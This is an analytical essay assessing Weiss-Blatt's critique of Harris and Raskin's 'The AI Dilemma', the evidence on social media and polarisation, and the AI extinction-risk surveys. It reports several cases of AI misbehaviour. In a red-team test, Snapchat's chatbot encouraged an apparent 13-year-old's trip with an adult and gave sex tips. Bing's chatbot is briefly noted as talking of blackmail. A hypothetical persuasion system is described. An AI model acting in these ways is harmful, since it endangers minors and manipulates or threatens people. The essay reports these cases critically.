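# Nirit Weiss-Blatt on Tristan Harris, the Center for Humane Technology and "The AI Dilemma"

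## Weiss-Blatt, Harris, Raskin and what "The AI Dilemma" said

Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher who studies how journalists, companies and activists talk about technology. Since April 2023 she has criticised how Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a San Francisco nonprofit, warn the public about artificial intelligence. Her main target is "The AI Dilemma", a talk of about an hour that they gave in March 2023. She argues that they reused the scare tactics of "The Social Dilemma", the 2020 Netflix film that brought them a mass audience. She also accuses them of misusing a survey about human extinction and of turning alarm about technology into a business.

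### From tech PR to "AI Panic"

In Israel, Weiss-Blatt did public relations for technology companies, then became a technology reporter and deputy editor. In a 2021 podcast interview, she recalled looking for academic research on technology journalism and finding almost none, since most studies of journalism dealt with politics. So she did the research herself, first in a doctorate on tech bloggers and then as a fellow at the University of Southern California.

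The fellowship led to a book, *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* (2021). "Techlash" is short for tech backlash, when press and public opinion turned against large technology companies in the late 2010s. Weiss-Blatt wanted to know when this shift happened and how the companies responded. She used a media-monitoring tool to find the peaks of coverage in 253,462 articles and blog posts, analysed 130 company statements, and interviewed 13 technology journalists and five PR professionals. In 2017, scandals replaced the product launches and business deals that had usually been a company's biggest stories of the year. Her favourite example of the earlier coverage is from 2012, when a string of suicides at Apple's supplier Foxconn received little coverage compared with new iPhones and iPads.

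She describes this history as a pendulum that swung from techno-utopianism to techno-dystopianism, and she thinks it went too far both times. "We've been over utopian, but we are clearly over-dystopian now," she said on "Battling Big Tech Backlash," an episode of the podcast *Tech'ed Up*. The book also criticizes the companies, and a good part of it catalogues their excuses. They present themselves as victims of bad actors, offer what she calls pseudo-apologies, and promise to "do better" in nearly the same words each time.

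Weiss-Blatt showed the same suspicion of both sides in *A Guide For Tech Journalists*, which she wrote for the technology news site Techdirt in May 2022. She warned reporters about overconfident people on both sides: "techies" who brag about their inventions and critics who accuse those inventions of atrocities. A reporter who quotes either, she wrote, should supply evidence and other perspectives. She mocked an article in which Mark Zuckerberg used a "celestial keyboard" to decide hour by hour how angry people would be, because nobody in it explained how that could work. If an outcome is unknown, she advised, reporters should say they don't know.

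Weiss-Blatt's early writing on generative AI, the kind that produces new text, images or sound, acknowledged its dangers. In November 2022 she tried several image generators for Techdirt and liked them, but she also found sexualised pictures of teenage girls on one service, warned about propaganda, and called for guardrails "now". By 1 March 2023 her worry had shifted to the press. In a Techdirt guide to the flood of AI headlines, she explained her idea of a "Techlash filter", which makes technology look scarier much as Instagram filters make people look younger. She sorted current headlines into ten "frames" that the media scholars Hannes Cools, Baldwin Van Gorp and Michaël Opgenhaffen had gathered in 2022, ranging from "Gate to Heaven" to "Frankenstein's Monster/Pandora's Box", and told readers that the panic had not yet peaked. Eight days later Harris and Raskin gave their talk in San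 Francisco. In September 2023, according to her *about me* page, Weiss-Blatt started a newsletter on the subject, "AI Panic".

### The Center for Humane Technology and "The Social Dilemma"

Harris was a design ethicist at Google, where in 2013 he circulated a presentation urging the company to respect its users' attention. He left at the end of 2015. Raskin is an interface designer who invented infinite scroll, in which a page keeps loading content as the user scrolls down. Harris, Raskin and Randima Fernando founded the Center in 2018 to educate the public, train technologists and advise legislators about the harm that consumer technology can do.

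Jeff Orlowski's film "The Social Dilemma" brought their case to a mass audience. Netflix released it in September 2020, and 38 million households watched it in the first four weeks. In it, Harris and other former industry insiders argue that social media companies make their money from advertising, so they build algorithms that predict and steer behaviour to keep people scrolling. The insiders blame this design for addiction, teenage depression, fake news and political polarisation. The film alternates the interviews with a drama about a fictional family. Vincent Kartheiser plays three executives in a control room who represent the algorithms, one each for engagement, growth and advertising. When the teenage son, Ben, swears off his phone for a week, the executives lure him back with a notification about his ex-girlfriend's new relationship, then feed him political videos until he ends up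 at an extremist rally.

### The argument of the talk

Tristan Harris says the turn to AI came in January 2023. He told Nate Hagens, the podcast's host, in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026) that people inside the AI labs called him and Raskin that month. Harris and Raskin then interviewed "the top 100 people in AI", as Tristan Harris put it in a conversation with Sam Harris that The Singju Post transcribed, and made a presentation from the answers. They showed it to heads of institutions and large media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, according to Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023).

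The San Francisco version is the best known, and The Singju Post has a full transcript of it. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the speakers as the people behind "The Social Dilemma". Harris compared his position to getting a call in 1944 from Robert Oppenheimer, who tells him that something called the Manhattan Project is about to change the world and that its builders are not deploying it safely. The talk became best known for his statement that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct because they cannot control AI. He asked whether people would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of going down with everyone aboard.

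Raskin followed with three rules of technology, which carry most of the argument:

1. A new technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities. Nobody needed a legal right to privacy, in his example, until mass-produced cameras came onto the market.
2. If the technology confers power, it starts a race.
3. If the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, and no single player can stop it.

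Harris used social media as an example, calling it humanity's "first contact" with AI because an algorithm fills the feed by calculating what will keep a person scrolling. Raskin called this "curation AI". Harris said the engineers only wanted to maximise engagement, and the result was addiction, shortened attention spans, polarisation and the "breakdown of democracy". He said humanity lost that first contact. By the time people understood it, journalism, elections and teenage friendship had become entangled with the platforms, which made the platforms very hard to regulate. In this account, generative models, or "creation AI", are the second contact, and Harris wanted society to act before the entanglement happens again.

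Raskin's explanation of why the second contact would be worse began with the transformer, a design for AI models that researchers introduced in 2017. Until then, image recognition, speech and robotics were separate fields. The transformer let researchers treat nearly everything as a language, including pictures, sound, DNA and brain scans, and train a model to predict the missing piece. An advance in one field therefore became an advance in all of them. Harris and Raskin named these systems "Gollem-class AIs", from "Generative Large Language Multi-Modal Model" and the golem of Jewish folklore, a clay figure that comes to life. Their examples included a model that reconstructs what a person is looking at from a brain scan, another that locates people in a room from Wi-Fi signals, and software that imitates a voice from three seconds of audio. Raskin concluded from the voice software that 2023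 was the year in which all verification by sight or sound would stop working. He also called 2024 "the last human election", meaning that whoever had the most computing power would win later elections.

The talk then turned to emergent abilities, unplanned skills that appear in a model as its makers enlarge it. Raskin described models that failed at arithmetic at successive sizes until, at some larger size, they could do it, and others that learned to answer questions in Persian after being trained to answer only in English. His most striking case was theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking. By his account, OpenAI's GPT models had none in 2018, reached the level of a seven-year-old child by January 2022 and nearly that of a nine-year-old by November, and researchers noticed only in early 2023. Harris concluded that a company can release an ability to 100 million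 people before anyone knows it is there.

Raskin then claimed that these systems had begun to strengthen themselves. One group of researchers had a model generate its own training data, pick the portions that improved its test scores, and train on those. Another model had learned to speed up computer code. "Nukes don't make stronger nukes," he said, but AI makes stronger AI. He called the resulting growth a "double exponential". He hedged more than his critics tend to acknowledge. He said the code work had not yet "fully been applied to itself", and a few minutes earlier he had said that progress "might tap out".

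### The race, and Snapchat

The speakers then moved from capabilities to the companies, their older area of expertise. Harris said Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. Microsoft had just put a chatbot into the Windows 11 taskbar. In the first contact, companies had raced "to the bottom of the brainstem" for attention. In the second, Raskin expected a "race to intimacy", won by whichever chatbot became the closest relationship in a person's life. He imagined a system called AlphaPersuade that would practise persuasion against itself, the way DeepMind's AlphaGo practised the board game Go, until no human could match it.

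The concrete example was Snapchat, which had recently pinned a chatbot, My AI, to the top of its users' list of friends. Raskin had tested it that same day while posing as a 13-year-old girl. He told it that a man 18 years older, whom he had met on the app, was taking him on a surprise trip out of state over his 13th birthday. The bot replied enthusiastically. When he asked how to make his first time having sex special, it told him to wait until he was ready and to practise safe sex, and then suggested candles and music.

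This is the best evidence in the talk. It is a single conversation that the tester steered, but teenagers were already using the product, so it matters whether or not any forecast about future AI comes true. Others soon found similar behaviour. Center for Humane Technology's *Press & Media* lists a Washington Post article of 14 March with a critical headline about the supposedly safe bot talking with the writer about alcohol and sex.

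### What they disclaimed and what they asked for

Harris and Raskin qualified their claims. Raskin praised a Spanish tutor that he had made with ChatGPT in 15 minutes, and he works on a project that uses AI to decode animal communication. They told the audience that the talk was not about the "AGI apocalypse". Raskin described this as a scenario in which artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas) improves itself and then grants a wish in a way that kills everyone. He called that "a significant and real concern" but a different subject. After Raskin introduced the word "Gollem", Harris explained the folklore behind it and added that he was not saying the models have minds or goals of their own.

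The Singju Post's transcript includes passages that weaken these caveats. Harris made the airplane comparison, which is about human extinction, near the start and again just before turning to solutions, so a listener could reasonably have thought the apocalypse was the subject. He also likened the standard method for making models behave, in which human ratings reward good answers, to clicker-training a nine-year-old, who will disobey as soon as you leave the room. That comparison fits poorly with the caveat that the models have no goals. Still, both caveats are stated plainly in the recording, and a fair critic has to address them.

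The policy request was milder than the imagery. Harris said the AI safety people he and Raskin had consulted all thought it would help most to "selectively slow down the public deployment" of large language models. He stressed that this did not mean stopping research or refusing to build AI. He wanted AI makers to carry the same burden of proof as airplane manufacturers, which regulators do not let put passengers on untested planes. Raskin relayed two further proposals, that companies should have to know who is getting access to a model and that they should be liable for the damage if it leaks. The speakers also wanted a televised discussion among the heads of the labs, safety experts and civic figures. Their precedent was the panel that followed "The Day After", a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched.

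Harris also answered the objection that slowing down would hand the lead to China. He said that reckless deployment would lose the contest because it makes a democracy incoherent, and that Beijing was holding back its own chatbots because it could not control what they said. Raskin added that Chinese developers often follow American releases. Facebook had shared a model with researchers 13 days earlier, and it leaked onto the internet within days. That example supports his point about models that anyone can download and copy. It applies less well to chatbots that stay on their makers' servers, as Snapchat's did, and most of his and Harris's complaints about deployment were about chatbots of that kind.

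### Dates

According to the Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the talk was recorded at a private gathering on 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Raskin's remark about Facebook's model is consistent with that date, since the company had announced the model on 24 February. The Center released the talk as a podcast on 24 March. On the same day, The New York Times ran "If We Don't Master A.I., It Will Master Us", an essay by Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The talk had also used a line from Harari, that AI is to the virtual and symbolic world what nuclear weapons are to the physical one.

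Harris and Raskin gave the talk almost three weeks before newspapers reported, on 29 March, the open letter in which Elon Musk and more than a thousand others called on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The talk asked for something narrower than the letter did. The video went up on YouTube on 5 April, so anyone who dates the talk by the upload will mistake it for a follow-up to the letter. Beneath the video, the Center urged viewers to call their political representatives and demand hearings on AI risk. The video had drawn about 3.4 million views by April 2024.

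On 26 April, three weeks after the upload, Weiss-Blatt (2023) announced a detailed breakdown of the talk on Techdirt, under the headline "Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You With Misinformation".

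## Her claim that the AI talk repeats "The Social Dilemma"

That headline contains two accusations, that the 2020 film misled its viewers and that the 2023 talk misleads its audience in the same way. Weiss-Blatt argued the second in some detail but relied on someone else's work for the first, because she had published very little about Harris before that month.

### What she had written before

Netflix released "The Social Dilemma" while Weiss-Blatt was finishing a book about the backlash against tech that the film added to. Yet neither Harris nor the film appears in her 2020 blog posts or in the book's introduction, and her own list of publications has no title about either from 2020 to 2022. About a month after the release, Weiss-Blatt (2020) told the trade magazine PRovoke that the techlash would get worse after the November election. She expected "some politicians and citizens" to cause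 chaos and tech to be blamed for it.

Weiss-Blatt had already made the general argument. In a 2022 podcast interview, Emerald Publishing's *Understanding the Techlash era*, she complained that once the press casts tech companies as the ultimate villains, anyone who opposes them becomes an ultimate hero. Her op-ed that year in The Daily Beast, *Don’t Be So Certain That Social Media Is Undermining Democracy*, argued against a run of alarming headlines in The Atlantic. Its subtitle began "Correlation is not causation", roughly what she would later tell Harris. In February 2023, she discussed the weak evidence for some claims about social media with Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology who hosts the podcast Peoples & Things.

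Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, had written the detailed critique of the film in September 2020. In Techdirt's *The Social Dilemma Manipulates You With Misinformation As It Tries To Warn*, he accused the film of using emotionally engaging misinformation to change what people believe, which is what it warns about. Its family drama reminded him of "Reefer Madness", the 1930s film now notorious as hysterical propaganda about marijuana. In the drama, he wrote, social media ruins a child's life in about two days and turns an ordinary teenager into an extremist within a week or two. He also complained that nobody in the film disagrees, that it ignores the activists and experts who had been working on remedies, and that its regretful insiders suggest little beyond "put down your phone".

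Those complaints hold up, as anyone who watches the film can check. Masnick is less convincing when he calls social media advertising "a joke" to show that platforms do not control people, because that is only his impression. He also quoted a more careful view from the media scholar Wendy Chun, who thought the idea of control was overblown but granted that much of what the companies know about their users is accurate.

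Weiss-Blatt reused much of Masnick's review, including its wording. His "godlike control", anthropomorphized "evil" algorithm and "three white dudes" became her "godlike power", anthropomorphized "evil algorithms" and "3 dudes in a control room". Her opening sentence paraphrases his headline. She offers little new evidence against the film, so a reader who wants the case for her first accusation must read his review.

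### Bicycles and unintended thoughts

Masnick also passed on a correction from Antonio García Martínez, who used to work on advertising at Facebook. Harris says in the film that nobody got upset about the bicycle, but it set off a large moral panic. Pessimists Archive, which collects old fears of new technology, posted a clip to prove it.

On 14 April 2023, in a Techdirt article called "The AI Doomers' Playbook", Weiss-Blatt referred to Harris as the "nobody criticized bicycles" guy and guessed that he would make a Frankenstein documentary next. She is right that people did criticize bicycles, and it was a careless error in a film about misinformation. But Harris was using the bicycle as an example of a tool that waits until someone wants it, unlike social media, which he said pursues its own goals. The historical error doesn't affect that contrast. The contrast does show him talking about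 software as if it wanted something, which comes up again in her later article.

Her other complaint that day was about Harris's line in the film that designers' decisions will give two billion people "thoughts that they didn't intend to have". She relayed Vinsel's objection that Harris gave no evidence that designers can purposely force unwanted thoughts on anyone. If the line means only that a notification, like a church bell, can make you think of something you weren't planning to think of, it is true. The objection holds if the line means that a designer can choose what two billion people believe, because Harris needed evidence for that and had none. The film's control room makes viewers more likely to take the line in this stronger sense.

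### The parallels, checked against the talk

In her Techdirt article of 26 April, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Weiss-Blatt argues that both works depict technology as a monster with godlike power over people, present causal claims as fact, and portray people as unable to resist it. She adds that the monsters' final goal "may be… extinction".

The talk contains plenty to support the charge about monsters. Besides the Gollems, Harris described social media as an "engagement monster" that took parts of society "into its tentacles". He said another monster stood behind generative AI, and he called the chatbot in the Windows taskbar an "alien intelligence". For comic relief, the speakers illustrated a model that feeds on its own data with a clip from "Little Shop of Horrors", a musical about a man-eating plant.

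The film was cruder than the talk in how it portrayed AI. Santa Clara University's *The Social Dilemma is a half missed opportunity* complained that the film anthropomorphizes AI "to the hilt", and that viewers might not realise until the end that the three men in the control room are software. Viewers who take the men for real people will suspect a conspiracy, and anyone who takes the talk's golem literally will fear a creature. Weiss-Blatt's objection to anthropomorphism applies to both the film and the talk. Describing a machine as if it had human motives or feelings makes it seem more capable than it is, and people then worry about the wrong things.

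Her handling of the key quotation is much harder to defend. She quotes the speakers explaining their new word: "Suddenly, this inanimate thing has certain emergent capabilities." In The Singju Post's transcript, Harris begins that sentence by saying he is not claiming that the models are "agentic" or "have their own mind and have their own goals". Weiss-Blatt dropped this disclaimer in a passage that accuses him of treating AI as a being. She also leaves out a similar qualification by Raskin, who had said that the Bing chatbot was not "agentically doing all this stuff" when it talked of blackmail. She could have quoted both remarks and still argued that an audience would remember the image of a clay monster better than the disclaimers, which is probably true.

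Weiss-Blatt's most lurid quotation, "Armies of Gollem AIs pointed at our brains, strip-mining us", does not appear in the transcript. The closest line is Harris's remark that technology "pointed at our brains" would not be illegal under "19th century laws". She may have copied the quotation from a slide, but she gives no timestamp, so for now it is safer to attribute it to her article than to the speakers.

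The parallels about godlike power and helpless minds hold up in part. The word "godlike" comes from the New York Times essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin, and the talk contains the idea but not the word. Raskin said that machines able to write persuasive stories would be like a "zero-day vulnerability for the operating system of humanity", a security hole that nobody has had time to patch. But in the talk, people hold much of the power. In one of Harris's examples, the Chinese Communist Party gives every American TikTok user a filter that imitates Biden's or Trump's voice, and society dissolves into noise. When he said that social media holds children's identity "hostage", he meant that a teenager without an account gets left out, which peer pressure explains without any theory of mind control. In a conversation at Goldman Sachs about the film, he said that users are worth more when companies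 can turn them into "predictable automatons". This claim is about companies' incentives and leaves open how well they succeed.

Extinction is the weakest item on the list. Her evidence is Raskin's parable, in which somebody teaches an AI to fish and it learns biology, chemistry and oceanography, then fishes all the fish to extinction. Raskin introduced it as an update to a children's story, just after explaining how models might improve themselves. It is a joke about learning that goes beyond its purpose, and the extinction it describes is of fish. The airplane comparison would have been much better evidence, because there the speakers do talk about human extinction. Even that would be a weak parallel, because the film worries about democracy and social collapse, and by 2023 Harris was warning of something worse.

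Weiss-Blatt also accuses Harris and Raskin of criti-hype, a word that Vinsel popularised for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims in order to attack them. In her 14 April article she borrowed an example from the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who argued that alarm about disinformation on Facebook helped the company's sales pitch, because advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. The talk's imagined AlphaPersuade fits this well, because a company selling persuasion could use Raskin's description of it as advertising. He said that such a system was "completely possible with today's technology" and would beat any known human at persuasion, but he offered no test of either claim.

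She is only half right that the monsters distract people from "real issues" such as deepfakes, bias and cybersecurity. Harris did tell the audience he was not there to discuss bias, fairness or automated jobs. But he and Raskin spent a good part of the hour on cloned voices, fraud and automated hacking, the kind of problems she wanted people to discuss.

### Did social media do what Harris says it did?

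Her complaint about causation is the most serious of the five, because the talk depends on the causal claim she disputes. Harris told the audience that a simple feed algorithm "was enough" to "break humanity", democracy included. If he is wrong, the warning about a second contact with AI loses its precedent. Near the end, Raskin predicted that people would ask to see the harm, admitted that it is very hard to trace a specific harm to a specific post, and told listeners to expect to feel as if the world were "gaslighting" them. Weiss-Blatt does not quote this passage, but it is some of the best evidence for her case, because it prepares an audience to treat a fair question as a kind of abuse.

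Harris had been more careful when a journalist pressed him. In October 2020 he answered the film's critics in an interview with Kantrowitz, *‘Social Dilemma’ Star Tristan Harris Responds to Criticisms of the Film*. He denied that the film blames social media for everything and listed other causes of loneliness, including inequality, drug addiction and the loss of public spaces. He also denied that the film depicts a cabal. He said the platforms "have a mind of their own" and had become a "digital Frankenstein" that nobody understands. He was already using the image of a monster in 2020, without the caveat about minds that he added in 2023.

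Harris also conceded some points about the film-making, while noting that he was the film's subject and not its director. When Kantrowitz objected that three scheming men look a lot like a cabal, Harris first defended them as a fairly accurate picture of how growth teams work, then allowed that it was "a fair critique". His most dramatic line in the film, "checkmate on humanity", came from a passage about deepfakes that the editors had left out. Kantrowitz asked whether such editing was the sort of thing the film decries, and Harris said the criticism might be fair. *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a long interview from that December, deals in part with his critics and with how to tell justified concerns from moral panics.

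Harris told Kantrowitz that social media had been a "dominant force" in the rise of conspiracy thinking. His main evidence was an internal Facebook finding that the company's own recommendations accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups. The figure is damning about how people got into the groups, but it doesn't measure what they believed beforehand or whether they would have found the groups anyway. Kantrowitz then pointed out that conspiracy theories also spread on WhatsApp, which had no ads and no algorithm choosing what people see. Harris replied that WhatsApp belongs to Facebook and that its read receipts make people feel guilty about not answering. This may explain why people keep checking the app, but not why conspiracy theories spread on it.

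The wider argument over social media and polarisation has gone on for years. In *What the Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy and Daily Life*, Raychoudhury (2022), then head of research at Meta, responded on the company's behalf to an article by Haidt. She pointed out that polarisation was falling in some parts of the world where social media use was rising. Meta has an obvious interest in the answer, and her comparison is only a correlation. Haidt (2022) later conceded in *Yes, Social Media Really Is Undermining Democracy* that social media may not be the primary cause of polarisation, but called it an important one.

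Experiments are better evidence, and several came out after Weiss-Blatt's article. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta recruited more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in Science in 2023 that users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In a companion experiment in Nature, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content some Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on polarisation. The Atlantic, which had published Haidt, ran an article that year headed *Is it possible that Facebook didn’t destroy American democracy*.

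These results do less to clear social media of harm than they seem to. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in Science that the comparison group was not seeing the usual algorithmic feed, because Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election. Even with more data from that election, changing one person's feed for three months could not undo ten years of using it, or show what happens to a country when everyone's feed changes at once.

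Other experiments have found effects. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left became a little happier and less polarised on political issues, but they also knew less about the news. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, in Science in 2025, reordered the feeds of about 1,250 X users for ten days. Seeing fewer hostile partisan posts made people warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. Germain Gauthier and colleagues, in Nature in 2026, found that seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed made some users' opinions more conservative. Switching the algorithm off did not move people back, partly because they kept following accounts they had found through it. That might help explain why the Meta experiments, which only switched the algorithm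 off, found so little.

So feeds can change what people think and feel, but only modestly in the studies so far. Harris's claim that they broke democracy goes far beyond this. Weiss-Blatt is right that he stated as fact something researchers were still arguing about, although "not proven" would be a fairer verdict than "misinformation". Williams (2025) offers a rival explanation in which social media matters a great deal, but not in the way Harris claims. In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, he argues that it removed the elite gatekeepers of the old media and so revealed popular opinions that already existed. If Williams is right, a better algorithm would not help much.

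### Levy and The Daily Beast

Steven Levy of WIRED connected the talk to the film before Weiss-Blatt did. He saw the New York version of the talk and wrote about it in March 2023 in "How to Start an AI Panic". In the passage that Weiss-Blatt quotes, he agreed that companies should be thoughtful about releasing AI, but found it "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse". His objection is milder than hers, and I think it is easier to accept because it allows that the danger may be real.

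The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) also offered a motive. In its account, people who had made careers out of criticising social media saw AI safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky getting all the attention, and "hastily adjusted their messaging to compete". The dates do not fit this account. The Daily Beast placed the talk a month after the open letter calling for a pause, but Harris and Raskin were giving it before the letter existed. Yudkowsky's article in Time, one of its examples of the competition, came out after the letter. The essay dates the talk to April but cites Levy's report on it from March. The cut passage behind "checkmate on humanity" also shows that Harris was warning about synthetic media by 2020 at the latest, long before the ChatGPT boom.

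The essay is more useful as a record of Harris's accuracy. At Google, he presented "email apnea" as if it were an accepted medical condition, and claimed that reading one email makes the liver release glucose and cholesterol into the blood. Later he told Joe Rogan's podcast audience that China gives its own children a wholesome "spinach" version of TikTok and exports the "opium" version. The essay uses the term "science populists", which the neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan coined for storytellers who sensationalize scientific facts. She was writing about Harari, but the description also fits Harris's worst claims.

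### What a repeated style can prove

This record is a good reason to trust Harris less when we have only his word, but not to doubt the parts of the talk that anyone can check, such as Raskin's conversation with Snapchat's chatbot. Quite a lot of the talk does rest on Harris's word, including what unnamed AI safety people told him on "dozens and dozens" of phone calls.

Masnick argued more broadly that nearly every new technology, from the telephone to chess, has set off a panic, and that almost none of the panics proved accurate. But people who collect old panics tend to choose funny ones, such as the panic over the waltz, and leave out warnings that proved right, such as the early ones about cigarettes. The argument also assumes that the panic over social media was a false alarm, which is what the two sides disagree about. Yudkowsky has written that the last panic, over social media, "turned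 out to be accurate warnings"; *The Case Against Social Media is Weaker Than You Think* quotes him in order to dispute it. If Yudkowsky is right, Harris's record should make people listen to him more closely. Weiss-Blatt therefore needs to show that the warnings about social media were wrong before she can use that record against the AI talk.

Her own writing contains a good counterexample. In her November 2022 article on image generators, she predicted that "seeing will no longer be believing" and that every video's authenticity would be in question. She called some of the possible consequences "downright terrifying". Raskin gave the same warning but added a date, claiming that all verification by sight or sound would break in 2023.

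## The extinction survey and the talk's other factual claims

Harris's claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction can be checked against the survey behind it, which is public. In her Techdirt article, Weiss-Blatt called this "a FALSE claim" (her capitals), which is her most specific accusation. Harris misreported the survey, but his "half" is correct for the people who answered the question.

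### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, studies expectations about the future of AI. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the team started with everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. The team set aside a random subset for another group's survey and emailed everyone else whose address it could find, about 4,271 people. Between June and August 2022, 738 of them responded, some only in part, for a response rate of 17%. Weiss-Blatt calls them "attendees", but they were authors whose papers had passed peer review.

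One question asked respondents to suppose that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median respondent gave it 5%, 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it zero. This question isn't specifically about extinction, as AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* points out, so the team also asked some respondents one of two narrower questions.

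The first question was how likely advances in AI were to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second was how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to lead to the same result. The median answers were 5% and 10%, and Harris used the second. AI Impacts itself noted that the second figure should not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. The team suggested that the difference was noise, since different people answered each question, or that naming a cause makes an outcome feel more likely.

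### 81 people out of 162

Weiss-Blatt found in the anonymised data that 149 people had answered the first question and 162 the second. She quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had counted only 81 people who answered 10% or higher. Weiss-Blatt objected to presenting those 81 people as half of a field with hundreds of thousands of researchers.

She doesn't say which group the 81 came from, but the medians show that they belong to the 162. They are exactly half of that group, which agrees with its reported median of 10% to within one answer. If they had been among the 149, they would have made up 54% of that group, and its median would have been at least 10% instead of 5%.

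The groups were small because AI Impacts assigned questions at random, to cover more topics without making the survey longer. The other 576 respondents should therefore not be counted as refusing to answer. Weiss-Blatt acknowledges that only some "were asked", but still counts the low numbers against the survey. A random subset is a fair sample of the respondents, though it gives a noisier estimate. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162), or about 8 percentage points, so the range around an estimate of 50% is roughly 42% to 58%. The margin would be about the same whether the 162 people were a random sample of 4,000 researchers or 400,000.

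The bigger problem is that 83% of the people AI Impacts contacted never responded. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were one and a half times as likely to respond as the others, they could make up 50% of respondents but only 40% of everyone contacted. If they were twice as likely, the true share would be 33%. The margin of error doesn't account for this bias, and a larger sample wouldn't fix it.

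Weiss-Blatt is right that the question is vague and has no time frame. Someone worried about a permanent dictatorship run by machines and someone worried about everybody dying could both answer 10%. Harris made this worse by leaving "disempowerment" out of the talk, and on Twitter he turned the result into a 10% chance that "EVERYONE DIES". His New York Times essay with Harari and Raskin did mention disempowerment, in parentheses. Weiss-Blatt attributes the phrase "over 700 top academics and researchers" to the talk, but it comes from that essay. The phrase gives the false impression that more than 700 people answered this question.

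She also objects to who ran the survey. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute handles AI Impacts' money, and Grace has written that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity". Weiss-Blatt compares this to Robert F. Kennedy Jr. researching vaccine safety. Shared beliefs are a good reason to check whether the method was slanted, but they don't show that it was. AI Impacts also published the data that she used to criticise it.

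Harris could have said that about half of the machine learning authors who answered this question saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad, which is still a startling result. His version is overstated and leaves out an important qualification, but "FALSE" wrongly suggests that the number has no basis.

### The larger surveys

The next round, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported on both rounds in the peer-reviewed Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025. Weiss-Blatt had written that it was no coincidence that the 2022 survey had not appeared in such a journal. But the same journal had published the nearly identical 2016 survey years before she wrote.

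The table gives the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 48% (559) | 38% (2,704) |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | median 5% (149) | 47% (1,321) |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 50% (162) | 51% (661) |
| AI causes it within 100 years | not asked | 41% (655) |

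Harris's "half" therefore held up with four times as many answers. But that was the highest of the four figures from 2023, and the lowest came from the question that nearly everyone answered. Adding a time frame lowered the number, as Weiss-Blatt might have expected, but only slightly.

In October 2025, Grace's *FAQ* responded to years of complaints, mostly with evidence from the 2023 round. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few left when extinction came up. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They probably didn't take the survey to spread alarm, so a large bias at the median is unlikely. This evidence is weaker support for Harris's figure,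 which depends on how many respondents gave answers above 10%.

Grace also conceded one of the main criticisms. She wrote that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction, and that summarising the results as "risk of extinction" can mislead. Some respondents had described other disasters in their comments.

Some sceptics did decline to take part, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the 2023 questions and thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said he doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. I find this more troubling than the sample size, because the engineers in Harris's airplane comparison would have test results and crash records, while the AI researchers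 were guessing about machines that nobody had built. Grace answers that the guesses at least disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Survey answers depend heavily on the question asked. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report asking researchers in mid-2024 to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. The survey received 4,260 usable responses from 99,516 invitations, a rate of 4.3%, so nonresponse is a problem here too. The results don't contradict AI Impacts' figures, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud this year. But they make it hard to believe that half the field is as alarmed as Harris's plane analogy suggests.

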